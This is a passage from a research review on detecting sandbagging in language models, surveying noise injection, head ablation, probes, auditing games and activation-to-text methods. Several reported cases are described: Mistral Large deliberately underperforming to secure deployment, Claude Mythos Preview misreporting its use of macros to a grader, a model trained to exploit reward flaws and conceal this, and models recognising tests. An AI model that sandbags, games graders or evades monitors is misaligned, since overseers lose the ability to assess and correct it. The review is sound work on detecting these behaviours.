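where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy with noise. For models asked to do their best, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. For models instructed to underperform, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Two password-locked models reached 5.0 on school mathematics and 3.1 on questions about hazardous knowledge, and stayed at about 1.0 when given the password.

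Taking the best of 500 results makes a lucky score up to 500 times as likely, which helps explain why honest models can have ratios slightly above 1. Luck can't explain the largest gains, but a high ratio may still mean less than it seems to. Since scores can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the model scored below 10% without noise. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so part of the rise could come from the model no longer avoiding right answers. A score that far below chance is evidence, even before noise is added, that the model recognises the right answers.

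In the most realistic case, nobody told the model to underperform. Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on arithmetic problems. While looking for the test files, it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two copies of the model with added noise solved all 30. When the note instead said that a poor score would prevent deployment, adding noise made little difference.

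The original model wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay within the threshold. The two copies that scored perfectly didn't mention the note, so noise may have made the model overlook its reason for underperforming without changing how it weighed that reason. The result still shows that the model could solve the problems.

### Switching off attention heads

A more targeted method also adds no answers. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked at how attention heads vary together when a model sandbags. They gave four open models the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for right answers and one giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt, then measured how strongly each pair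 of heads was related:

S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

S is a sum over several correlations ρ between the two heads' outputs. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to S and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so strong correlations dominate. The team linked the strongest quarter of all head pairs and divided the heads into groups of closely related ones.

Sandbagging reduced the links within groups for every model and all four ways of forming the groups. The average head lost links to between 0.3% and 1.7% of all other heads. Rewording the honest prompt changed this figure by up to 0.24 percentage points, which is only slightly less than the smallest of these losses.

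The team then switched off the heads that had lost the most links by setting their outputs to zero at the last token. In every comparison, this recovered more performance than switching off the same number of random heads, on average. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Since zeroing an output can't add knowledge, any rise well above chance shows that the model already had the knowledge.

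The effect varied a lot between models. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on general-knowledge questions when sandbagging, 20% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 47% when the selected heads were also switched off. Mistral-24B's score fell from 24% to 19% when both changes were made. A tester who had tried only Mistral-24B could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

Niyigaba and colleagues also compared methods on two password-locked models. Weight noise raised accuracy to only about 16%, a much less encouraging result than the ratios Tice and colleagues reported. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 18–39%. The most elaborate method, a version of the head method that also trains the selected heads on correct answers, reached 52% on both models. The simplest method, putting five worked examples in the prompt without changing the model, did about as well, reaching 58% and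 51%.

The team doesn't claim that losing links causes sandbagging. Choosing the heads also requires one prompt that makes the model more honest and another that makes it less honest, and an auditor may not know whether the first prompt has worked.

### Whether the knowledge exists and whether the model uses it

All of these methods depend on performance improving. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, tried to tell withheld knowledge from missing knowledge by reading activations before the model answers. They describe each answer with two variables. K is 1 if the model has the knowledge, B is 1 if the model expresses it, and each is otherwise 0.

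| Knowledge exists (K) | Knowledge expressed (B) | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Gives the right answer |
| 1 | 0 | Gives a wrong or evasive answer despite knowing the right one |
| 0 | 1 | Invents an answer |
| 0 | 0 | Refuses or admits that it doesn't know |

Lu and colleagues call the second row deception and the third hallucination, and leave out the fourth. B is a slightly awkward variable because a model that invents an answer has no knowledge to express. The scheme still separates two kinds of wrong answer that can look the same to a user.

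The team trained a model to withhold knowledge it had. They first asked it simple questions about cities, films, athletes and songs, and treated every right answer as proof of knowledge. They then picked some of these questions at random and trained the model to answer some wrongly and others evasively. This training might have erased the original knowledge, so the team tried several prompting tricks that bypass a model's restrictions without supplying facts. These recovered the right answer to 75.4% of the questions, and the team kept only those questions as examples of withheld knowledge.

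A classifier then read the model's activations at the last token of the name in the question. It distinguished withheld knowledge from missing knowledge with 81% accuracy. It was much worse at predicting whether the model would use what it knew, and misclassified 44.5% of the questions that the model answered correctly as cases of withholding. An auditor who relied on it would often accuse a model that was answering honestly.

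The experiment's design helps explain this imbalance. The team chose the withheld facts at random, so the model had to memorise which ones to withhold. A model that sandbagged on one subject might leave a clearer trace. The 81% may also partly reflect the model's familiarity with the names, which Ferrando and colleagues could detect at this same token.

#### Steering towards the right answer

For a causal test, Lu and colleagues took the difference in average activations between questions the model answered correctly and questions where it withheld the answer. This direction and the one along which the activations varied most defined a plane. They rotated each question's activations within that plane in steps of 10 degrees and checked the model's answer at each of 35 angles.

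Steering made about 47% of the evasive answers and 45% of the deliberately wrong ones correct at one or more angles, but almost none of the invented answers. It worked more often in the opposite direction, turning 64% of right answers into evasions and 53% into wrong answers.

Counting a success at any of 35 angles is lenient, and an auditor who didn't know the right answer couldn't tell which angle had produced it. But the team applied the same rule to the questions where knowledge was missing and found almost no successes, which is good evidence that the two groups differ internally.

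The same numbers show that when steering fails, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Prompting had already recovered every withheld fact in this test, yet steering failed on more than half of them. With r at about 0.46 and f near zero, a tester who starts at even odds and sees steering fail should still put the chance that the model knows the answer at 35%.

### The auditing game

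In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, one team prepared five test models and a second team of three or four investigators had to find the ones that were sandbagging. The institute worked with the research organisation FAR.AI and with Anthropic.

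Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of tasks and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three, built from other models, were honest. The tests also covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. The investigators could compare each model with a small reference model they knew to be honest, but they could not compare the five models with one another.

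The investigators estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
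|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

At first, they were right only about Oak. After training, they were right about Cedar and Maple but no longer about Oak. In their first report, they recommended deploying only Cedar. The scoring rule probably encouraged extreme estimates, but it doesn't explain why they suspected every honest model.

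Much of the trouble came from treating ordinary weakness as suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab partly because it scored almost exactly 50% on the science questions, which the reader took as a sign that the model had calibrated its score. Yew was the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected it to be more capable than the original, and distrusted it when it repeated commands that had already failed.

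Prompting also misled them. They tried system prompts that should not affect ability, such as Bible verses, and some of these raised honest models' scores at least as much as sandbaggers' scores.

#### What the probes picked up

The investigators told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, had it read true and false statements, and trained probes on its activations as it read. They then applied the probes to the test answers. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern.

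Later analysis supported this reading. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it sandbagged than when it had the password, even after the team accounted for which answers were right. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, since the probes tended to indicate more deception in the games where Cedar played correctly.

The probes also raised false alarms. Harmless habits of phrasing in Baobab and Oak set them off, and the investigators noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple looked suspicious because they had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. When they used a larger and more varied set, it no longer did.

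The probes failed on Oak, with scores no higher when Oak sandbagged than when it had the password. As a useful check, the investigators had told each model to sandbag and looked at whether its probe scores rose. Oak's did not, so they disregarded its probes. In the end they gave little weight to any of the probes, although the probes would have led them to somewhat better guesses than the transcripts and prompts did.

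#### One worked demonstration

In the second phase, the investigators trained every model except Yew repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, and kept the version that improved most on the test. They ran out of time to train Yew, or to use demonstrations of the hacking tasks or tic-tac-toe. Cedar's scores rose sharply, to above the level it reached with its password. When the researchers trained Oak on a demonstration of the hacking tasks after the game, it improved by about 35 percentage points, so one demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

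A single example sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. After the game, the researchers also tried tic-tac-toe, and most models rose to nearly 100%. The single example taught them the task, because the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way and a model could win by copying the example.

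After training on one science question, Cedar's tic-tac-toe score rose by 41 points, to 100%. The question contained no tic-tac-toe moves, so the training must have revealed a skill Cedar already had. Improvement on a different kind of task still isn't a reliable test for sandbagging, because the reference model improved by 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on a programming example.

The size of a gain can also be misleading. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking tasks by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the lock. Training Oak on tasks where it wasn't sandbagging barely raised its score on the hacking tasks, so a tester without a demonstration of the right task would have missed the sandbagging.

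After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the models' weights. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, a difference too small to rely on. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that had only been told to underperform. Noise may work well when a prompt tells the model to underperform but poorly when the underperformance has been trained into the weights.

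Features for errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in Cedar and Oak. But on the same tests, the most active feature in unmodified Llama-3.3-70B was for declining unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken that feature's activity for evidence of sandbagging.

The game used only ten test models, including five from a practice round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate detection rates. But it does show that several methods that look good when researchers know the answer can fail when they don't.

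### Latent abilities that nothing holds back

Baobab's 10-point gain raises a question about what the investigators were looking for. If the demonstration taught Baobab no science, it brought out a latent ability that nothing was holding back. In an online commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom, two of its designers, concede that password-locking has the same structure as this ordinary underperformance. In both cases, the model would do better under some other condition, such as a different system prompt.

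Elicitation can therefore separate missing abilities from latent ones, but it can't show why a latent ability hasn't appeared. Taylor and Bloom suggest that the game should have either ruled out ordinary underperformance by first training the honest models on demonstrations, or required the sandbagging models to represent themselves as deliberately underperforming. Cedar and Oak probably didn't represent themselves that way, since training had given them the behaviour directly, without a reason for it. A model with a reason to underperform might reveal it in its written reasoning or its activations, but it might also resist attempts to elicit the ability.

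For many purposes, a tester doesn't need to know whether a model is withholding an ability or lacks it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes training on demonstrations as a reliable way to remove sandbagging, even when nobody can confirm that it is present. A tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can therefore train it before testing it. This requires permission to train the model, which outside testers don't always have, and good demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. The institute still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

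Why a system doesn't do something matters more when the question is whether it will stay within a limit. Training the coding agent on a demonstration may get it to edit files outside its folder, but may also teach it that such edits are welcome. The trained copy's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what the original was aiming for. To find out why the original stayed in its folder, the tester has to examine the original's internals.

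## How far can readings of internals be trusted?

Suppose a probe indicates that the coding agent wants to edit the outside file and is holding back for now. How seriously to take this depends on how often the probe correctly flags such agents, how often it flags other agents by mistake, and how common such agents are.

A system is falsely restrained if it favours crossing a limit and stays within it only until crossing would be advantageous. In an illustration with invented numbers, 1,000 systems have never crossed some limit, and 5% of them are falsely restrained. A probe flags 80% of the falsely restrained systems and 10% of the rest.

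| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely restrained | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not falsely restrained | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A flagged system has a 40/135 chance, or about 30%, of being unwilling rather than unable, so most flags are false alarms. For a system with a clean reading, the chance is 10/865, or about 1.2%. If a second probe with the same error rates also flagged the system, the 30% would rise to 77%, provided the two probes' errors were independent. Probes that share training data probably share errors too, in which case the second adds little.

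In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a July 2025 update from the AI Security Institute, Bloom and Cooney describe using a language model to look for signs of sandbagging in 2,700 records of past tests. The model had caught 84% of the sandbagging in a trial on fabricated records. It flagged 12 of the real records, and after reading them the researchers judged all 12 to be false alarms.

That monitor read text, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. Researchers can measure a probe's error rates only where they know the truth, usually in models they have told or trained to hide something. The rates may be worse in other cases, for several reasons.

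### Information the model does not use

A tester can use a probe to read correctly what a model's activations contain and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour. In the maze study, probes could read a map at tokens where patching a single layer did not change the model's moves.

The same can happen with a property that seems closer to motive. The post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes an 8-billion-parameter model instructed to sandbag. One direction in its activations distinguished prompts framed as tests from other prompts with an AUROC of about 0.81, even with new framings.

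Steering along this direction made no clear difference to how much the model sandbagged at any strength tried. It should have made a difference if recognising a test had driven the sandbagging. A probe also scored only 0.54, close to chance, at predicting which questions the model would fail on purpose. An auditor who relied only on the 0.81 result might have reported that the model underperformed because it recognised a test. These results are preliminary, and the steering may have been too weak to reveal an effect.

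### A real cause with the wrong label

Steering can confirm that a feature affects behaviour, but the feature may represent something other than what the researcher expects. In a 2026 experiment on why models sometimes choose to end a conversation, a researcher sent Gemma-3-12B harmful requests, let it reply, and then paused for what the prompt called a well-being check. The model could continue or end the conversation, and the prompt suggested ending it if the model felt upset or uncomfortable.

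One feature strongly affected whether the model ended the conversation but had almost no effect on whether it refused the harmful request. The texts that activated it most were definitions, policy documents and FAQs, so it seemed to encode explanatory language. Given the setting, someone who hadn't checked those texts could easily have labelled it "discomfort".

The researcher therefore guessed that explaining its choice made the model more likely to end the conversation, and tested this by changing only the prompt. Requiring an explanation more than doubled the rate at which the model did so, and forbidding one cut the rate by about half. It is still unclear why explaining has this effect. Strengthening the feature did not increase the model's attention to the harmful request.

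The experiment covers only one model and one way of offering it an exit, but it is a good example of how to check a label. The steering result was consistent with both "discomfort" and "explanation", and choosing between them required a different kind of test. Similarly, a feature that keeps the coding agent in its folder could seem to represent respect for the user's wishes but actually encode the formal style of permission notices.

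### Probes that respond to wrongness

The most troublesome mistake in telling unwillingness from inability is to confuse intending to fail with merely failing. Either way, the model gives wrong answers and may represent them as wrong.

The institute's team first studied this by prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate a much weaker model without being obvious about it. An answer counted as sandbagging only if the model got the question right normally and wrong under this prompt. The team trained a probe on honest and dishonest role-play, as the investigators in the auditing game later did. The probe did very well on all the tasks. A second language model, which read the written answers and reasoning without seeing the sandbagging prompt, did worse on harder tasks.

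The team then used hacking challenges and the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Prompting the model to hide its abilities cut its accuracy from 46% to 26%, which left only 17 transcripts that counted as sandbagging. Probes separated these from honest transcripts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the text monitor. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on ordinary chats, the better probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging transcripts (88%) and flagged 2% of the honest ones.

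Some of the false alarms had recognisable causes. The probes responded when the model had failed many times and was writing code that it probably represented as wrong. They also responded to mentions of a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted". Bloom and Cooney suspect that the probes pick up both intent to deceive and plain wrongness. Such a probe would wrongly flag an honest model struggling with a task beyond its ability.

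One reader of the update objected that when the prompt contains an instruction to sandbag, a probe may be detecting the instruction, whether or not the model follows it. The researchers doubted this but agreed they had no strong evidence against it. Another reader suggested training a model to answer honestly despite the instruction and checking whether the probe still fired.

Detectors that read only text have similar problems. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a passage of text. The classifiers caught 89% of deceptive answers when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. A language model that the team tested as a monitor tended to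 treat wrong answers as suspicious (a correlation of −0.66).

### Traces of the training itself

Safety researchers worry about sandbagging that results from training rather than from instructions in a prompt. To approximate this, the institute's team trained four test models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two had a password lock, and two sandbagged only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Within each pair, one model learned from transcripts of prompted sandbagging and the other from the honest answers of a much weaker model.

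The team trained new probes on each test model. The probes worked well on the model that had a trigger phrase and had learned from prompted sandbagging. They did worse on its password-locked counterpart and on both models that imitated a weaker model.

The team offers a plausible reason why the probes failed on the imitators. In transcripts of prompted sandbagging, the model sometimes reaches the right answer, writes "Oh wait" and argues for a wrong one. The weaker model almost never does this, so a model trained to copy it may learn to give wrong answers without learning to represent a deception. If so, the probes missed a withheld ability because the model had no deceptive intention for them to detect. In the institute's later auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that similar probes flagged one sandbagging model, failed on another and made an honest one look suspicious.

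A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to fail maths problems when the prompt mentioned an external audit. A probe trained on activations from this model and the original told the two apart perfectly on new questions. But it also flagged 99% of examples from two models with harmless fine-tuning. It had learned to detect fine-tuning, so it would have flagged almost any model that a developer had fine-tuned for any purpose. In the illustration above, if a probe flagged every falsely restrained system and 99% of the others, the probability that a flagged system was falsely restrained would be about 5%, the same as before the test.

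The remedy is a matched honest model, trained the same way except for the behaviour of interest. Soopal and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the same prompts with every answer correct. A probe trained on this pair again separated the two perfectly, and it falsely flagged at most 1.5% of the honest model's examples.

The probe's success did not replicate when the team repeated both kinds of training from new random starts. On three new pairs of models, the same probe had AUROCs of 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The two lowest scores are far below chance, so on those pairs the probe mostly ranked the honest model as more suspicious.

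The team also trained probes on four pairs and tested them on a fifth. To pass, a probe needed an AUROC of at least 0.9 and false alarms on at most 10% of honest examples. Probes passed on one of the five held-out pairs, or two when the training data included three kinds of harmless model. One of the five sandbagging models had barely learned to sandbag, so its result is hard to interpret, but the other results are enough to show that one matched pair is too few.

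One kind of harmless model changed the format of its answers when the prompt mentioned the audit, with almost no effect on accuracy. Two of the four probes the team tried on it flagged those answers. These two probes were responding to a change that the audit marker caused, whether or not the model was withholding anything.

Matched honest models are much harder to obtain in a real audit. If a developer suspects that ordinary training has left a model falsely restrained, there is no second model with the same training but a different motive to compare it with. The nearest substitute would be an earlier version of the model or a copy trained without some of the data, but both would differ from the suspect model in many other ways.

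Auditors can look for anomalies without specifying in advance what sandbagging looks like. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Gemma-2 model that answered multiple-choice questions with nearly random accuracy unless a trigger was present. The method found a very strong anomaly in the model's activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions, without anyone reading its answers. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the most anomalous prompts disclosed how an automatic grader worked. Such results can direct an auditor to the right prompts, but the auditor would still have to find out whether training had hidden an ability or damaged it.

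Training can also teach a model to defeat monitors that read its activations, so error rates measured on models without such training may understate how often the monitors fail.

### New models and new thresholds

A probe that ranks cases correctly can still misclassify them on a new model. When the institute's team compared the two Llama models on multiple-choice questions, probes separated honest from sandbagging answers perfectly in both, with an AUROC of 1. But in the larger model the two groups of scores were closer together, and all the scores had shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer separated them.

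AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose honest answers score between −3 and −1 in one model and sandbagging answers between 1 and 3. In another model, the ranges are 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The AUROC is 1 in both, but a threshold of zero, which works for the first model, flags every honest answer in the second. Someone with labelled examples from the second model could move the threshold to 2.5, but an auditor with one suspect model has no such labels.

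In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on new tasks after training larger probes on more varied data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. To apply a probe to an agent, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", then take the difference, so a shift that affects both scores equally cancels out.

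They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions. The advantage is small, but the probes cost far less to run. However, the language models could not see the agents' private reasoning, and the team left out some of the strongest commercial models because they blocked too many requests.

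The wording of the question also mattered. The general question caused false alarms on the second set, which had longer transcripts, so the team had to ask directly about a hidden side task. An auditor who doesn't know what a system might be hiding can't always ask such a specific question.

These probes detect statements that the model represents as false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't aim to detect intent. If a falsely restrained agent does its work and says nothing untrue, such a probe has nothing to detect until someone asks the agent about its reasons. Even then, the probe can help only if the agent has some representation of its actual reasons.

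### When probes beat the model's own answer

Reading a model's activations takes access and effort, so it is worth checking what its outputs already reveal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 language models whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each contained one change that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time. Yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument missing from the probe's training data.

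The model might seem to be concealing what it knew, but its output scores suggest something simpler. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible word a score. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin,

m = score for "yes" − score for "no"

and the model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. But it was above zero for every question, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

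Subtracting a single constant, chosen using other forms of argument, from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average margin to about zero. The ability was already present, but a bias towards one word hid it.

| Measurement | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
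| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to less than 0.01 in the largest model. That model's written answers were less accurate than the middle-sized model's, mostly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Comparing the probe with the margin can help diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance. If both do well, the model has the information but a poor threshold for expressing it. If only the probe does well, the information isn't reaching the output, and finding it requires internal access. If both do badly, the model may not have the information.

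A second task came closer to the last two cases. The smallest model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position, again answering "yes" every time. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so internal access added some information. With four to six moves, the figures fell to 0.538 and 0.581, and the model had probably lost track of the position.

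Probes added less when the models wrote conclusions in their own words. Ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as probes did. When the 4-billion-parameter model's conclusions were judged strictly, the text properties had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

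Villuri and colleagues tested small models on artificial tasks, and none of the models had a reason to hide anything. A strategic model might control its output scores as well as its words. Still, their comparison is a sensible minimum requirement for any claim that a probe has found hidden knowledge.

Asking the model directly takes even less effort, but honest models sometimes confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, including whether it had been trained to underperform on certain tests. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on 6 of 11.

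Internal access is most valuable when the same words can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two test models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. After the team removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial was false. A probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. At those rates, if 5% of systems were falsely denying the goal, a flag would be correct about 62% of the time.

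Both models were fine-tuned to have their traits, so the probe could not have succeeded just by detecting fine-tuning. Some general difference between the models might have helped it, but the team's probes could also distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

### Turning activations into text

Probes answer questions that a researcher has already thought of. During audits before release, Anthropic has also used a method that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations, h, and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction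 close to the original, as measured by

share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. The share is 0 if every reconstruction is just that average and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. After training, it reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this measure requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the team first trains the copies on summaries of text and then penalises large departures from that style.

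#### Unspoken awareness of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned the possibility of a test. However, the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That is relevant to a developer who wants to know whether the model avoids blackmail because it objects to it or because it suspects someone is watching.

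To measure this more widely, the team generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. On 7 of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test.

Nobody can check these readings against what the model represented, so the team checked whether they changed in the expected direction. The readings rose when the team steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when the team steered it away. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same.

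The readings aren't calibrated, so finding awareness in 20% of transcripts does not mean there was a 20% chance that the model suspected a test. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions qualifies also makes false positives more likely. If each description had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests for AI systems. A conversation's topic can therefore cause false alarms, as it can with probes.

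The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens examined often fell outside the relevant passage.

#### Judging motive

The descriptions of a model's internals sometimes contain false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the text. A reader can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

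The team followed this advice when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported the result of a calculation. The right answer was 491, but the team had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Those references alone might have suggested a plan to mislead the user, but because none appeared earlier, the team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. A graph of the features involved supported a simpler account, in which the model had already worked out 491 and gave that answer more weight than the tool's result.

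An example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model, suggests a worse motive. During training, a task required the model not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of the model's internals presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone.

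The team tested a similar reading in a simple experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt described a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team took descriptions in which even numbers would earn a reward and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the model's choice. The experiment supports the reading of Mythos Preview only indirectly, because it involved a different model and a much simpler task.

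In another experiment, AI agents audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes discovered the hidden motive without access to the model's training data. These descriptions came from a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

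## What can internals show about a limit the system has never reached?

Training had rewarded the hidden motive in that version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there was something inside the model to find. There may be nothing to find when a system has never reached the limit in question. Suppose the coding agent has always worked on a simulated computer that contains only its project folder. It has never edited a file elsewhere because there were no other files, so its training as an agent can't have rewarded it for making such an edit or for deciding against one.

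Researchers who study refusals or sandbagging have examples whose correct labels they know. When an agent has never reached a limit, they have no examples of it there, so they can't train a probe to recognise what happens at the limit or measure how often the probe is wrong.

### Why finding nothing means little

Many networks that learn by trial and error estimate how much reward each option will bring. In a simple version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

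error = Σ (predicted value of the option − reward received)²

The sum covers only options the agent has tried. An edit outside the folder adds nothing to it, so two networks can have the same error even if one gives that edit a high value and the other a low one. Training on other options still affects the edit's value, because the network uses the same weights for all its estimates, but no reward corrects it. Similarly, a network that has never had more than 60 litres in its tank need not contain a record of whether it would stop at 100.

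Finding no representation of the limit is therefore consistent with both a harmless agent and one that would edit every file it could reach. If 90% of harmless agents show no trace of the limit, and so do 90% of the others, finding no trace doesn't change the odds that an agent is harmless. It would be reassuring only if agents that would go further usually showed a trace, and nothing in their training would cause that.

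Language models are slightly different because their training text includes descriptions of file permissions and of people who ignore them. Even before anyone trains them as agents, they may well have features that represent editing other people's files. But finding such features would show only that a model can represent the option, which is also true of a model that would never take it.

### Supplying the missing ability

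If the agent has never had the option, a tester can provide it and see what happens. For the coding agent, the tester could add a second folder to the simulated computer, along with a tool that can write to it and a worked plan for fixing the program by editing a file there. Nothing outside the simulation would change.

Before the agent acts, the tester uses probes to read its activations for signs that it represents the edit, expects it to work, and is rejecting it. The tester must train these probes on options inside the limit, where the truth can be checked. For example, a probe for expected success could be trained on edits in the project folder, some of which the system allows and some of which it denies. The tester would then use steering to test whether what the probes detect affects the agent's choice.

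The tester also needs a matched edit inside the limit, such as an equally good repair in a new part of the project folder that uses the same tool and needs a plan of the same length. If the agent ignores both edits, it may only be slow to use new tools. Each run should offer only one of the two edits, so that the agent can't ignore one because the other fixes the problem.

Finally, the tester deletes any instruction to stay in the project folder and repeats both versions. Suppose the agent makes the inside edit in 90% of runs with or without the instruction, but makes the outside edit in 5% of runs with it and 80% without it. The gap between the two edits is then 85 percentage points with the instruction and 10 without it, so the instruction accounts for 75 of the 85 points and something else accounts for the other 10.

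| Reading for the outside edit | With the instruction | Without it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the option | Not made | Not made | Nothing yet, since the plan or the probe may have failed |
| Represented, but expected to fail | Not made | Not made | The agent still believes it is unable |
| Represented and expected to work | Made | Made | Only inability had kept the agent in its folder |
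| Represented and expected to work | Not made | Made | The limit depends on the instruction |
| Represented and expected to work | Not made | Not made | The agent has some other reason to stay in its folder |

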